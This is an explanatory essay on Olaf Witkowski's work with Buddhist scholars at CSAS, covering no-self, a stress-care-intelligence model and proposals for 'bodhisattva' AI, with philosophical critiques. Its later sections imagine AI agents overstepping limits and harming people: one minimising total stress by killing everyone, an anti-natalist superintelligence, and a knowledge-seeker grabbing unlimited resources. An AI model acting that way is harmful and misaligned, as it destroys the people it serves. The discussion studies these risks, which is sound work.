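# Olaf Witkowski's Work with Buddhist Scholars on Self, Care and Artificial Agents

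## Who worked together, and what did they do?

Olaf Witkowski is an artificial life researcher who works in Japan. Since about 2020 he has collaborated with Thomas Doctor, a scholar and translator of Buddhist philosophy, and with several scientists at the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), a research group in Kathmandu, Nepal. Its members study what Buddhist teachings about the self and compassion imply for biology and artificial intelligence. In their papers they argue that an agent needs no permanent self, and that intelligence grows with the range of things an agent cares about. They also propose modeling artificial agents on the bodhisattva, a person in the Buddhist tradition who vows to help every sentient being, instead of on a machine that pursues a target set in advance.

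### The people

*Artificial Life—Next Generation Perspectives* (Witkowski, Ikegami and colleagues, 2020) defines artificial life as the theoretical study of features of living systems, such as evolution and the brain, using computer simulations, robots and chemical experiments. Witkowski described its subject as "life as it could be, as opposed to life as we know it" in Lux Capital's 2023 podcast *Simulating Evolution*.

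Witkowski came to the field through languages. He learned many as a child and later tried to program a conversation partner like the early chatbot ELIZA; he compares himself to a kid who wants to build a friend. He took his doctorate under Takashi Ikegami, his co-author on the 2020 editorial, and was later a visitor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. According to the institute's profile *Olaf Witkowski*, he studies collective intelligence and how information flows through living systems. Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *Panelists for the 12th International Symposium*, a conference programme from November 2024, lists him as founding director of Cross Labs, an AI research institute in Kyoto, and president of the International Society for Artificial Life. He also co-founded CSAS and is its AI lead scientist.

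Doctor directs CSAS and is principal of the Rangjung Yeshe Institute, the Buddhist college that hosts it. He trained in Tibetan studies in Copenhagen and earned a doctorate in Buddhist studies at Lausanne. Since the late 1980s he has also studied philosophy at Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling, a Tibetan monastery in Kathmandu, where he is a senior translator for the lamas. His English translations include a Tibetan commentary on the *Mūlamadhyamakakārikā*, the founding Indian treatise on emptiness.

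Three others co-wrote the 2022 paper with them. Elizaveta Solomonova, of McGill University in Montreal, researches dreams, sleep and meditation, especially states between waking and dreaming. Bill Duane was an engineering executive at Google for years before becoming its "Superintendent of Wellbeing". He runs strategy for CSAS. Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, studies how living systems process information and make decisions at every level from molecular pathways to populations.

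### Four Buddhist ideas

The first idea is no-self. Buddhists who teach it accept that people have a sense of being someone. They deny that there is a self that is "one, permanent and in control", as Doctor and Linkenhoker (2023) put it in *What Buddhism Can Teach Us About Artificial Intelligence*. In this view, selves appear even though no such selves exist, which explains the "apparent selves" in the center's name.

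The classic illustration comes from an old dialogue, the *Questions of King Milinda*. The monk Nāgasena tells the king that "Nāgasena" is only a name and that no person can be found behind it. The king asks who, then, wears the robes and keeps the vows. Nāgasena responds by asking whether the chariot the king came in is its axle, its wheels, its frame, its yoke, all the parts together, or something apart from them. The king says no each time. "Chariot" is a name that people use where those parts are present, and "Nāgasena" works the same way. Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) cite the parable in *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* as a description of living things. They write that every object is a temporary configuration over a long enough time, so the distinction between a lasting thing and a bundle of processes becomes less clear.

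The Indian philosopher Candrakīrti tells of a man who fears that a poisonous snake has moved into the wall of his house. The man searches the house for an elephant, finds none, and stops worrying. According to *Losing Yourself* (2024), from the Barre Center for Buddhist Studies, the moral is that people who sense something wrong with an idea often refute a different idea and leave the troublesome one in place. The snake stands for an inner controller who stays the same from year to year, which someone may still take for granted after giving up on an immortal soul.

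Emptiness extends the thought from persons to everything else. In *Building Bodhisattvas*, an article he wrote alone in Buddhistdoor Global, Doctor defines emptiness as the idea that everything depends on other things, so nothing has an existence or identity of its own. Things still exist in this view, as the king's chariot did when it carried him to the meeting. In the joint paper, the group also applies the idea to acts of knowing. The knower, the known thing and the act of knowing each depend on the other two, and analysis cannot show that they are either separate or identical.

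Translators usually render the Sanskrit word duḥkha as "suffering", meaning the dissatisfaction that runs through the lives of craving beings and keeps them acting. Doctor and colleagues prefer "stress", which they define as the gap between an agent's current state and its optimal one. The choice matters for their later argument because "suffering" suggests a feeling, whereas a bacterium that regulates the sugar around it has a gap to close whether or not it feels anything.

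The bodhisattva belongs to Mahāyāna, or "Great Vehicle", Buddhism. The group gives the bodhisattva's vow as "for the sake of all sentient life, I shall achieve awakening". Awakening here includes omniscience, meaning direct knowledge of all things both as they are and as they seem to the minds that perceive them. The bodhisattva seeks it in order to help others, so the tradition links care with insight. The vow has no end date and excludes nobody. An ordinary person can take it, perhaps in a ceremony, and will still have the same human limits afterwards. Buddhist writers connect the vow to no-self, because a person who sees that there is no lasting individual who must prevail has less reason to seek advantage at other people's expense.

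### The first grant and the webinar

The Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for the early work. Its first grant, described in the foundation's *Where Selves Are Mere Appearance*, ran from 1 March 2020 to 1 August 2022, and Doctor led the project. The foundation argued that Buddhists, by stressing how deeply people are interconnected, have developed a system of moral reasoning that could inform decisions about AI, though it conceded that no-self looks remote from the pressing needs of people who build the technology. The team planned to produce mainly an academic handbook that paired key Buddhist concepts with AI problems, including moral decisions and unexpected consequences. It would then test the resulting model through workshops and publications.

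The foundation lists a single result under this grant, the 2022 joint paper. The handbook is not there.

Early in the collaboration, Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *New partnership with the Center for the Study of Apparent Selves* announced the arrangement and a free two-day public webinar on Tuesday 17 and Wednesday 18 November. The notice gives no year, but it must be 2020, because the grant period included only two Novembers and 17 November 2021 was a Wednesday. The panel consisted of Doctor, Duane, Solomonova and Witkowski, but not Levin.

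Each session lasted an hour and a half. The first day was about what the absence of essence implies for cognitive science, AI and internet technology, and the second was about emptiness and compassion. In their notice, the organizers argued that people need some sense of stability to feel safe, and that the teaching of emptiness seems to take it away but also points to an interdependence full of care. They suggested that engineers and cognitive scientists face a version of this tension, because they often assume that things are stable and permanent while working every day with systems in which everything depends on everything else. A second notice, Shedrub's *The Interplay of AI and Buddhism*, has the same names and topics and a promise of recordings, but neither notice includes what Witkowski or anyone else said at the sessions.

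### The 2022 workshop, *Insights* and the joint papers

In May 2022 Doctor and colleagues published the first of the two main joint papers, *Biology, Buddhism, and AI: Care as the Driver of Intelligence*. By then Levin had joined the authors, and the group's interests had widened. CSAS began with Buddhism and AI and later added developmental and evolutionary biology, according to Mandalas' *About Center for the Study of Apparent Selves*.

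The same year, CSAS researchers held a workshop in Nepal with Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche, the abbot of Ka-Nying Shedrub Ling and founder of the Rangjung Yeshe Institute ("Rinpoche" is a Tibetan honorific). The workshop led to *Insights*, a collection of short essays that explain scientific discoveries from various fields to religious leaders, on subjects such as artificial minds and the merging of technology with biology. The collection exists in English and Tibetan, and CSAS has invited scholars from other fields to add to it. It resembles the promised handbook, except that it brings science to Buddhist teachers rather than Buddhist concepts to AI. The institute's undated notice, *Center for the Study of Apparent Selves (CSAS), Announcement of First Publication*, doesn't list the essays' titles or authors, so Witkowski's part in the collection remains unclear.

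Doctor continued the project's public outreach after the first grant ended. In a March 2023 article, Doctor and Brie Linkenhoker, founder of the educational media producer Worldview Studio, described the project as a two-way inquiry into AI from a Buddhist perspective and Buddhism from the perspective of AI. They wrote that much current work on AI aims to give the network a sense of self, which Buddhists regard as the root of a great many problems. Witkowski did not sign the article and may not hold this view as strongly.

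The second joint paper, *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* (2023), appeared online on 30 June 2023. A few weeks later Witkowski recorded the podcast interview with Lux Capital, in which he came close to the group's themes but never mentioned CSAS or Buddhism. He described simulated creatures that begin by eating one another and end by helping one another, and asked "how come we care for each other?" He also remarked that illusions of agency can feel entirely real to the person who has them. Both topics may come up naturally in artificial life, and the interview doesn't show how he sees the Buddhist half of the work. The public record on that subject consists mostly of texts he wrote with others.

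### The second grant

The second grant, again under Doctor, ran from 28 July 2023 to 28 June 2024. According to the Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Human Flourishing through Models of Care and Intelligence*, the team holds that AI cannot emulate human intelligence unless it has the capacity to care. The group aimed to help develop an AI agent with the characteristics of a bodhisattva. It planned a first gathering of AI researchers and Buddhist scholars, a period of close collaboration, and a final meeting in the Himalayas that would lead to an edited volume or a special issue of a journal. It also planned a storytelling project for the technology sector and the general public.

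At a workshop at Namo Buddha in Nepal, members of the CSAS team discussed whether humans or AI systems are more trustworthy. The Templeton World Charity Foundation reported on the workshop in *Humans or AI* (2024), the day before the grant ran out, but did not name those who attended or say whether this was the planned final meeting. In the accompanying video, Chökyi Nyima Rinpoche takes up the same question. He welcomes what technology has done for travel and medicine, but he worries that careless reliance on AI could "shrink human dignity" and widen the gap between rich and poor. On the question of trust, he answers that a kind intelligence helps everyone, whether it is human or artificial.

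The foundation's grant page lists no volume, journal issue or agent. Doctor's writing from June 2024 suggests that the agent was still an idea. In his article for Buddhistdoor Global, written before a conference in Taipei that month, he spoke of beginning to "envision" bodhisattva-like systems and called his reflections preliminary.

### The Kathmandu symposium and after

CSAS sponsored a larger meeting, Rangjung Yeshe Institute's *The 12th RYI International Symposium*, at a Kathmandu hotel on 16 and 17 November 2024. Its theme was "The Scholar-Practitioner in the Age of AI". Many of the talks dealt with how AI will affect Buddhist translation and teaching, and the Buddhist studies scholar John Dunne spoke about the group's "Bodhisattva AI".

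The group had its own roundtable, "The Study of Apparent Selves". The programme lists all five people who wrote the 2022 paper, along with two newer participants: Iman Gurung, a medical researcher turned political adviser in Nepal, and Paul Colognese, a mathematician who works on detecting and controlling the goals of AI systems. Their shared abstract describes human beings as interconnected, changeable and "profoundly capable of care", and proposes to apply that picture to health, education, peacebuilding and the environment. Some versions add the aim of testing models of intelligence on many kinds of physical material. The abstract is too broad to commit the panelists to much, but what each of them argued is in the recordings, which the college has put online.

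There is little public record of the collaboration after that. Levin used its vocabulary in a 2025 conference talk, *The Biology of Apparent Selves* (Thoughtforms Life), but he gave the talk alone. In May 2026 Witkowski became co-founder and chief scientist of an AI company, where he leads research on systems meant to learn from experts' unwritten judgment and practical skill. The company's announcement (Cognisee, 2026) lists his presidency of the International Society for Artificial Life and several past research posts but not CSAS, though that omission does not settle whether he still works with the group.

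## How can an agent care if it has no permanent self?

In the 2022 model by Doctor and colleagues, care belongs to a process that keeps correcting itself. Such a process needs a goal and some way to work toward it, but not a permanent owner. They present the model partly as a contribution to the long debate, among philosophers who write about Buddhism, over whether genuine care is possible in a world without real individuals.

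### Stress, care and intelligence

The model starts from goals. The group writes that any intelligent system can reach a goal with some competence even when circumstances change. The system works in a "problem space", the range of conditions it moves through on the way to a solution. An animal looking for food moves through physical space, a cell adjusting its chemistry through metabolic space, and an embryo growing a limb through a space of possible body shapes.

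Stress is the gap between a system's current state and its optimal state, and the optimal state can change with the situation. Stress can also arise when parts of a system have conflicting goals. Care is "concern for stress relief", and an observer can recognize it by what the system uses energy to try to change. Intelligence is the degree to which the system can identify stress and find ways to relieve it.

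The group's account of care requires only feedback, not self-awareness. The system measures its state, compares it with a target, acts, and measures again. A bacterium qualifies, and a thermostat would seem to as well. The group would probably accept the thermostat as a very minor case, because they see no sharp line between cognitive systems and other systems. They prefer to ask what kind of intelligence a system has, and how much.

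### Selves that grow and shrink

The group defines a self as an illusory model that an agent's perceptual systems build. The agent uses the same machinery to model itself and others. Someone who sees a dog scratching at the door supposes it wants to go out, and she explains her own walk to the door in the same way. When she puts on a coat, she does so for a modeled person who will be slightly different by the time she is outside. The group argues that whatever makes an agent act for this changing self can also make it act for others. If lacking a permanent self ruled out caring for others, it would also rule out looking after oneself, which agents do all the time.

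This shows that care for others is possible. It doesn't give anyone a reason to care about everyone equally, because a person still shares a body and memories with their future self and not with a stranger.

The size of a self depends on the scale of its goals. A bacterium manages the sugar nearby with a little memory and prediction. A dog has wider concerns but probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can have goals that outlast their own lives. A self's boundary also moves within one lifetime. Every animal was once a single egg cell, then a collection of cells building a body, and later a creature that finds its way around the world.

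The group's best example of a changing boundary comes from cells. Most signals between cells are chemicals that one cell releases and another picks up, but gap junctions join the insides of neighboring cells, so a molecule can pass straight from one into the next. If an injury makes calcium surge in one cell, the calcium spreads through these junctions with nothing to mark where it came from. The receiving cell can't distinguish a trace of its own past from a trace of its neighbor's, so it responds as though the injury were its own. A cell that harmed its neighbor would therefore be affected itself within seconds.

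The cells cooperate as a result. Doctor and colleagues stress that they are no less selfish than before, but the self they are committed to is bigger and has bigger goals. A single cell works toward becoming two cells, while a connected group can work toward a hand with the right number of fingers, a goal no single cell could represent. The process can also run backward, resulting in cancer. When cells lose too many of these connections, they may return to the goals of single-celled life and treat the rest of the body as outside environment.

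The biology gives good reason to think that a self can expand without any part of it being the "real" self. It is less useful as a model of kindness between people, because the cells cooperate when they cannot tell whose signal is whose, while someone who sits up with a friend who has a toothache knows that the pain is the friend's. The group says that much work remains to find out which ways of connecting agents would best promote collective intelligence and care.

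For agents without gap junctions, the group proposes that sensors which normally track the agent's own state begin to track the states of others. They write that this is all the change requires, but an agent can notice another's distress without caring about it, as a card player may when he sees an opponent's distress and raises the bet. To care, the agent must also make the other's relief one of its goals. The group includes this elsewhere, when they speak of making others' stress "a primary goal".

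They have a separate argument against an inner controller. To control her next thought completely, a person would have to know what it would be, in which case she would already have thought it. Otherwise an earlier controller must have chosen it, with another controller before that one, and so on without end. She can, however, take up practices that gradually change the kinds of thoughts she tends to have. The argument works only against complete control. A person could still have partial control, such as deciding to think about dinner without knowing which dish will come to mind, but that doesn't require a permanent self either.

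### What an agent cares about and what it can reach

The group borrows the light cone from physics, where it contains the events that a signal from here and now could reach and those that could have affected the present. An agent's physical light cone contains the states it can reach from its present state and the past states that could have led to the present one. Its care light cone contains the states it cares about, which can lie anywhere. For example, people care about ancestors they cannot help and descendants they will never meet.

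In the group's diagrams, time runs up the page and space runs across it. A tick has a tiny care cone and a human a larger one, while a bodhisattva's has no limit. The cone shape is a simplification, because the group thinks of both regions as clouds of probability. It also sketches some irregular shapes, including those of a "historian" whose care lies mostly in the past and a "futurist" concerned with complicated scenarios to come.

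Their worked example is a chess player. Each point in the diagram is now a position on the board, and the physical light cone contains the positions that legal moves can reach. The care cone might contain positions in which the opponent is in checkmate. A player who has lost her queen and both rooks may still hope for a ladder mate, which uses such pieces to drive the king to the edge of the board. Unless she can promote a pawn, that mate is inside her care cone but outside the physical one. A position can also be reachable but lie outside her care cone because she doesn't read far enough ahead to consider it.

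The second half of this example blurs the distinction between care and intelligence that the definitions had made. A player who misses a mate in six moves wants to win as much as one who finds it, but she lacks foresight, which belongs under intelligence. The group then says that a perfect player, who sees every possibility, would have a care cone covering every possible board. Such a player knows more than a beginner but need not want anything more. The example also conflicts with the group's earlier claim that goals cease to exist once the care cone covers all possible states, since the perfect player is presumably still trying to win.

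An example invented for this report shows how concern differs from skill. An agent can supply 6 degrees of heating in total. Its own room is 2 degrees too cold and its neighbor's is 8 degrees too cold, which makes 10 degrees of stress. If the agent cares only about its own room, it uses 2 degrees and stops, leaving 8 degrees of stress. If it cares about both rooms, it uses all 6 and leaves 4. The agent has the same heater and thermometers in both cases, so the extra reduction in stress comes from wider concern rather than greater skill.

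The agent that cares more also ends up less content. With the narrow goal, the stress it is concerned about falls from 2 degrees to zero. With the wide goal, that stress falls from 10 degrees to 4, and the agent has no heat left. Doctor and colleagues accept this consequence and expect growing care and intelligence to keep bringing new problems, never a lasting peace. The heating example does not establish the further claim that wider care makes an agent more intelligent.

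### The SCI loop

The same five researchers published *Toward an ethics of autopoietic technology* the next year, this time with Witkowski as first author, according to The Levin Lab's *Peer-Reviewed Papers*. The paper returns to the model and connects stress, care and intelligence in a feedback loop, the SCI loop. An agent perceives a mismatch between what is and what should be. Its concern to close the gap leads it to use its intelligence, and as its intelligence grows, it can take on larger problems, which bring new stress.

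The 2022 paper defined stress as the gap between the current state and the best one, whereas the newer definition counts only a mismatch the agent perceives. If a thermostat's sensor sticks at 20 degrees while the room freezes, there is stress by the 2022 definition but not by the newer one, because the thermostat registers no mismatch. The newer definition gives the agent something like a point of view, though a very limited one.

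"Biology, Buddhism, and AI" also treats the mismatch as evidence that facts about what exists are tied to ethics. This is partly right, because a full description of a bacterium's behavior has to mention the state it is working toward. But that state is what "should" happen only from the bacterium's point of view. A tumor has target states too, and nobody has a duty to help it reach them.

Doctor, writing alone in Buddhistdoor Global, explains how a loop changes over time. A system that seeks out stress grows in intelligence, one that only maintains the status quo stays the same, and one that avoids stress shrinks. A student who looks for problems she cannot yet solve would grow, while one who drops every course she finds hard would shrink. Doctor adds that ignoring stress "is itself a form of caring about it". This is plausible for someone who leaves a bill unopened out of fear, but as a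 general rule it makes the theory hard to test, because both responding to stress and failing to respond would count as care.

Doctor writes that loops can also merge and split, and the joint paper treats them as individuals only because of how they behave. No permanent core has to survive when they merge or split. Cells that join through gap junctions are an example of merging, and cancer cells that break away are an example of splitting. The 2022 paper also gives the example of chess teams that combine people and computer programs. The partners pool their different concerns and may play better together than apart.

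Witkowski and his coauthors use "stress transfer" for what happens when one system's problem becomes another's. The first system sends a signal, and the second responds in a way that relieves the first. This requires a protocol, a settled way of turning signals into helpful behavior. For example, a person who wants to find the cats among thousands of photographs labels some of them and trains a program on those. The labels determine which answers count as errors, so her problem drives changes in the program until it can sort the rest. Stress can also travel the other way, as when a program reports an obstacle and its user changes how she runs it.

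The authors conclude from these transfers that technology is a partner in a rich relationship with people, not a mere tool. They want neither side to be subordinate and propose "integration and mutual respect" as the default. The conclusion is easy to accept as a description of influence, because people do reorganize their work around what their machines report. But people do not usually owe respect to things that merely affect them, such as the weather, so the moral half of the conclusion depends on whether a machine's stress matters to the machine.

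### Is an error signal a kind of suffering?

Doctor and colleagues find stress in two standard kinds of machine learning. In supervised learning, a loss function measures how far a program's output is from the expected answer, and training reduces that distance. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The group equates negative reward with its concept of stress, then writes more cautiously that both techniques show "a strong analogy" with stress in living things.

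Equating stress with negative reward fails for a mathematical reason. Suppose a task never ends and the agent discounts future rewards by a factor γ < 1 per step. If an engineer adds the same amount c to every reward, the total value of every course of action rises by c/(1 − γ), so their ranking stays the same. An agent that receives −1 for bad steps and 0 for good ones therefore has the same best strategy as one that receives 0 and 1. If negative reward were stress, the first agent would be under stress and the second would not, even though their rewards differ only by a constant.

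The paper's main definition of stress, as distance from the optimum, avoids this because adding a constant leaves that distance unchanged. But under that definition, any result short of the best possible counts as stress, even a very good one. This is odd if stress means pain, though it fits the broader dissatisfaction of duḥkha somewhat better.

The definition still leaves out feeling. Doctor and colleagues at one point describe stress as "essentially, unhappiness", but having a loss function is not evidence of unhappiness. If the cat program keeps giving wrong answers, its owner can bring the loss to zero by changing the labels to match them, but it would be strange to call this kindness to the program. Buddhists do teach that people can end much of their dissatisfaction by giving up what they crave. A change of target can therefore bring real relief, but in that case there was someone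 who felt dissatisfied before the change.

The group answers partly by explaining its method. They say that their terms take on their meaning where the disciplines meet and that their aims are "pragmatic before philosophical". They also expect mind to come in degrees, so they would not look for a point at which a mere error becomes an experience. This reasonably defends using "stress" to compare bacteria, people and programs, but it gives less support to the ethics. The bodhisattva vows to help sentient beings because their lives can go badly for them, and the size of an error does not show that a system has such a life.

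### Does a machine have anything at stake?

Like a plant, a machine might have something to lose even if it felt nothing. The word "autopoietic" in the 2023 paper's title comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, and describes systems that keep producing and renewing their own parts. *Entangled Autopoiesis* contrasts these systems with machines that follow a blueprint supplied from outside, and notes a continuing debate over whether the idea applies to technology.

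Kathryn Nave, who wrote *A Drive to Survive*, explains that organisms are special because the structures that channel their flow of energy depend on that same flow to exist (the host reads out the passage in Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*). For example, a water pipe can stand empty for years, but a blood vessel needs the oxygen it carries to keep its own walls alive.

Doctor and colleagues acknowledge that artificial systems often need people to keep them in existence. In such cases, they suggest, one may want to consider "the whole system including the maintainer". This fits their view that selves have no fixed boundaries, and the combined system does have something at stake. But that is only because it includes a living person, just as a gardener and her lawnmower together have something to lose only because the gardener does.

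They could reply that asking "whose stakes are they?" assumes the fixed boundary they reject. They could also say that living things depend on others too. A heart cell would soon die outside the body, and a baby would not last long without its parents. These are fair points, and needing a maintainer does not settle whether something has stakes of its own. But a heart cell does part of its own upkeep, burning fuel and repairing its membrane, while the lawnmower does none.

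The group also imagines a person whose spouse receives an artificial kidney, then other artificial organs, and finally an artificial brain that works just as the old one did. They see no step at which the spouse turns into a robot that only simulates a marriage, so they would base moral duties on how much care a being can show, now or potentially. This is a good argument against excluding machines because of what they are made of. We can learn little from it about machines in general, because the imagined spouse had a life to lose from the start and each replacement preserves it.

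Some machines might do part of their own upkeep. In *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a solar-powered robot that moves toward light when its charge is low, so its own behavior affects whether it keeps running. Recharging alone would not meet the stricter definition of autopoiesis that he takes from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, which requires a system to regenerate its material parts and maintain a boundary. Schwitzgebel also doubts that autopoiesis is necessary for consciousness, so he would treat having stakes and having feelings as separate questions.

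*The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care* (2025) sets out two minimal conditions for this kind of vulnerability, drawn from Heidegger. The agent must be part of its environment, and it must drift toward a terminal state unless something counteracts the drift. The paper notes that developers often treat vulnerability as an obstacle to avoid, although living things survive and care for one another under these same conditions. The solar robot appears to meet both. A trained cat program does not, because it would be unchanged after a year on a disk without having done anything to stay that way.

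## Why prefer open-ended care to fixed goals?

The people who build a machine must decide what it will work toward, whether or not the machine has anything at stake. Doctor and colleagues think engineers usually choose goals that are too narrow. They propose the bodhisattva's vow instead, which they call "a practical design principle for advancing intelligence" in both people and machines.

The parts of their argument are spread across the 2022 paper. In order, they are:

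1. Engineers drive learning systems toward goals that they set in advance.
2. The range of things an agent can care about limits its intelligence, so an agent becomes more intelligent when it takes on the stress of others.
3. An agent that recognizes no permanent self has no special self to protect, and can extend the same concern to everyone.
4. The bodhisattva's vow makes this concern unlimited in space and time, and the work has no end state.
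5. People who want more capable and more benevolent artificial agents should therefore try to build ones that can take the vow.

The group cautiously suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may require radically expanding what counts as a goal. They write that building an agent that could take the vow would be "a profound challenge".

### Goals set in advance

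The group finds a preset goal in every kind of machine learning they survey. The cat-spotting program is trained to match its labels, and the reinforcement learner is trained to maximize its rewards. A clustering algorithm, which sorts unlabeled data into groups, minimizes a quantity such as the distance between points in the same group. Even when programs evolve by competing with one another, someone has chosen the problem that determines which survive.

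This is accurate about training, but a narrow training target can still produce broad abilities. Developers first train a large language model to predict the next piece of text. To predict text well on every subject people write about, the model has to learn a good deal about each one.

A trained system may also pursue something other than its target. A program trained to recognize cats may learn to find sofas if every cat in its training photographs is sitting on one. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly argues that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. An engineer who somehow trained an agent on the vow would still have to check what it had learned.

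The vow is itself a goal set in advance, and its wording never changes, but it leaves open what helping will involve. Both "keep the room at 20 degrees" and "keep whoever is in the room comfortable" are instructions chosen beforehand, but an agent can only follow the second by finding out who is there and what they like. Hershock (2025), in *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, likewise writes that the aim of Buddhist practice "is not predefined", because practitioners work out how to respond as their wisdom and compassion grow. The group's contrast is more convincing as one between goals the designer specifies in full and goals whose details the agent has to keep discovering.

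### Does wider care make an agent more intelligent?

The group writes that making the relief of others' stress a primary goal "necessarily" expands an individual's cognitive boundary and increases its intelligence. The rest of the argument depends on this claim, which *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts almost unchanged.

The heating example already gave a reason for doubt, since the agent that began to care about its neighbor's room got no better at heating. In other work, Levin also measures intelligence by skill. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, his 2022 paper on recognizing unfamiliar minds, he imagines a dog whose goal is on the far side of a fence. A dog that walks around the fence, moving away from the goal for a while, is more intelligent than one that wants the same thing but stays pressed against the fence. To find what all minds have in common,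 Fields and Levin (2022) also look at how competently minds navigate, in *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition*, published a month after the joint paper.

Part of the trouble is that the phrase "can care about" refers to an ability, which people may not use. Levin, in *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, describes the cognitive light cone as the scale of the largest goal one "could possibly pursue". That scale does go with intelligence, because pursuing a goal for the next century takes memory and foresight. But a climate scientist who is indifferent to the next century is as able to pursue such a goal as a colleague who worries about it. Thevow changes what someone does care about, while the link with intelligence concerns what they could care about. The group more or less concedes this gap when they say that a person who takes the vow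 will in many ways go on thinking "just as before".

The group can still claim that caring about more problems tends to make an agent better at solving them. A doctor who decides to treat refugees has a reason to learn their language, and the group expects new bodhisattvas to train gradually in insight. This is plausible for people because they can learn, but an agent that couldn't learn would only have more problems it couldn't solve.

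In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. On this view, an agent could have this skill to a superhuman degree and use it only to calculate digits of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For instance, a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not remain intelligent for long.

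The disagreement is partly about what "intelligence" means. If intelligence includes breadth of concern by definition, the pi calculator isn't very intelligent, but it could still outwit everyone who tried to stop it. Bostrom also has a more direct counterexample, a superintelligence that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It would still have reason to gather resources from far across the universe to plan for the planet and defend it better, so its knowledge and reach would be enormous despite its narrow concern.

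The group could reply that this agent does care about distant stars, because they identify care by what a system spends energy on. But by that definition, an agent could care about something and still take it apart for raw materials. Care in this sense may well grow with intelligence, but it doesn't protect anyone. Concern for others' welfare would protect them, but the group has not shown that such concern grows with intelligence.

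*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the orthogonality thesis for evolved minds. What an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so its intelligence involves values from the start. This describes animals well, but their values need not be generous, and a tick's are not. Bostrom's thesis also covers agents that did not evolve, and it allows for a bodhisattva machine. He thinks people might, through deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare, and he only denies that they can count on benevolence or "spiritual enlightenment" to come with the intelligence.

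### Three rivals to the vow

Buddhist tradition calls the first expression of universal care "the root of omniscience". To explain why a promise to be infinitely good should matter so much for knowledge, the group compares the bodhisattva with three other characters with unlimited ambition.

One agent vows only to know everything. The group thinks this agent would be less impressive, because it wants to measthe world but has no drive to change it, and may become passive. But people often change the world to learn about it. Physicists, for example, dig tunnels many miles long for particle colliders. An agent that wanted to know everything would need unlimited instruments, computers and energy, so what it might do to get them seems more worrying than passivity.

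Another example is a tyrant who vows to subjugate everyone, everywhere and always, for personal pleasure. The group replies that personal wishes are limited, however greedy a person feels. People mostly want similar kinds of pleasure, wealth and health, so the tyrant's demands soon become predictable, while a bodhisattva has to respond to the different needs of endlessly many beings. This comparison is stronger because a helper, unlike a tyrant, cannot treat everyone alike. But the tyrant's simple goal may still require complicated means, since he would have to know what each of billions of unwilling people was planning to keep them obedient.

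The hardest case is Māra, sometimes called the Buddhist devil, who tried to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening. Māra wants nothing for himself. The group gives his pledge as "Wherever there are beings, let me prevent their awakening!", so his attention to others seems as wide as the bodhisattva's. They tentatively argue that he is still less intelligent than the bodhisattva, because he only wants to preserve the status quo, which takes less measuring and modifying than endless transformation.

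But preserving the status quo takes work, because people meditate, teach one another and have sudden insights. Māra would have to notice whoever was making progress and find a new way to stop them. He would also have to anticipate every move the bodhisattva made. The group's theory supports this objection, because it describes life as a constant effort to hold a set point against a disruptive environment. If a bacterium shows intelligence by keeping its sugar level steady, then Māra shows a great deal of intelligence by preventing everyone in the universe from becoming enlightened.

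The group also compares Māra to impersonal limits such as entropy, inertia and the finite speed of light. A Māra of this kind needs no intelligence and isn't a rival mind, but if Māra is a mind, he is evidence that universal concern can be malicious.

### What no-self adds

In the group's account, ordinary people feel that they themselves deserve special care. A bodhisattva who has seen through the self keeps this feeling, but now perceives every sentient being as worthy of care, "with the same force and naturalness" as they once perceived only themselves.

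Someone who concludes that her own pain deserves no special attention might come to care about everyone's pain equally, or about nobody's. The traditional sequence supports the group's case, because a bodhisattva takes the vow out of love for all beings and cultivates the deeper insight afterwards, so the concern is there before the insight makes it impartial. A machine would need a source of concern too, because a program with no model of itself doesn't favor itself but doesn't care about anyone else either.

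### A vow without an end state

The group claims that goals cease once care covers every possible state. The perfect chess player already raised a problem for this claim, and the bodhisattva raises it again, because the group says she has both infinite care and infinite goals.

Their partial answer is that a new bodhisattva in human form has unlimited care but a finite physical light cone. They write that both are necessary, because with limited care she would be an ordinary person, and without the physical limit she would be "pure perfection", outside any context. This explains why the bodhisattva always has work left to do, but not how she chooses among the states she can reach if she cares about all of them.

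A better fix would be to separate caring about a state from wanting it. A father cares whether his daughter is sick or well, so his care covers both states, but he wants only one of them. Care can then cover everything and leave goals intact, but the group would have to give up the claim that infinite care abolishes goals.

The vow also seems to name awakening as an end state. Writing alone in Buddhistdoor Global, Doctor calls omniscient awakening the bodhisattva's ultimate goal, a state of "complete and stress-free knowledge", though he adds that it seems unattainable. In the joint paper, the bodhisattva gladly accepts a project that never ends. The two accounts are compatible if the bodhisattva can keep moving toward awakening without ever reaching it. But a machine would need some way to detect whether it was getting closer.

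### Could the vow become a fixed goal?

The obvious way to program the vow is to minimize everyone's total stress. The group comes close to this when they call stress "a real-time indicator of care" that tracks progress on an objective function. Bodhisattva care would then be another fixed goal, though a very large one.

A fixed goal of minimizing total stress would also have bad shortcuts. Suppose three beings have stress levels of 5, 3 and 1, for a total of 9. Years of patient help might bring the total down to 2, but the agent could bring it to zero by painlessly killing all three.

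The philosopher Thomas Metzinger describes a gentler version of this outcome in his thought experiment *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)* (2017). He imagines a compassionate superintelligence that respects human interests and knows more about ethics than anyone. It finds that conscious creatures suffer much more than they realize, and that "no entity can suffer from its own non-existence", so it concludes that it would be best if no future beings existed. Metzinger wants to show that such a conclusion could come from real altruism rather than a malfunction. He isn't predicting that this will happen, and he notes that anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new beings into existence, generally oppose killing those already here.

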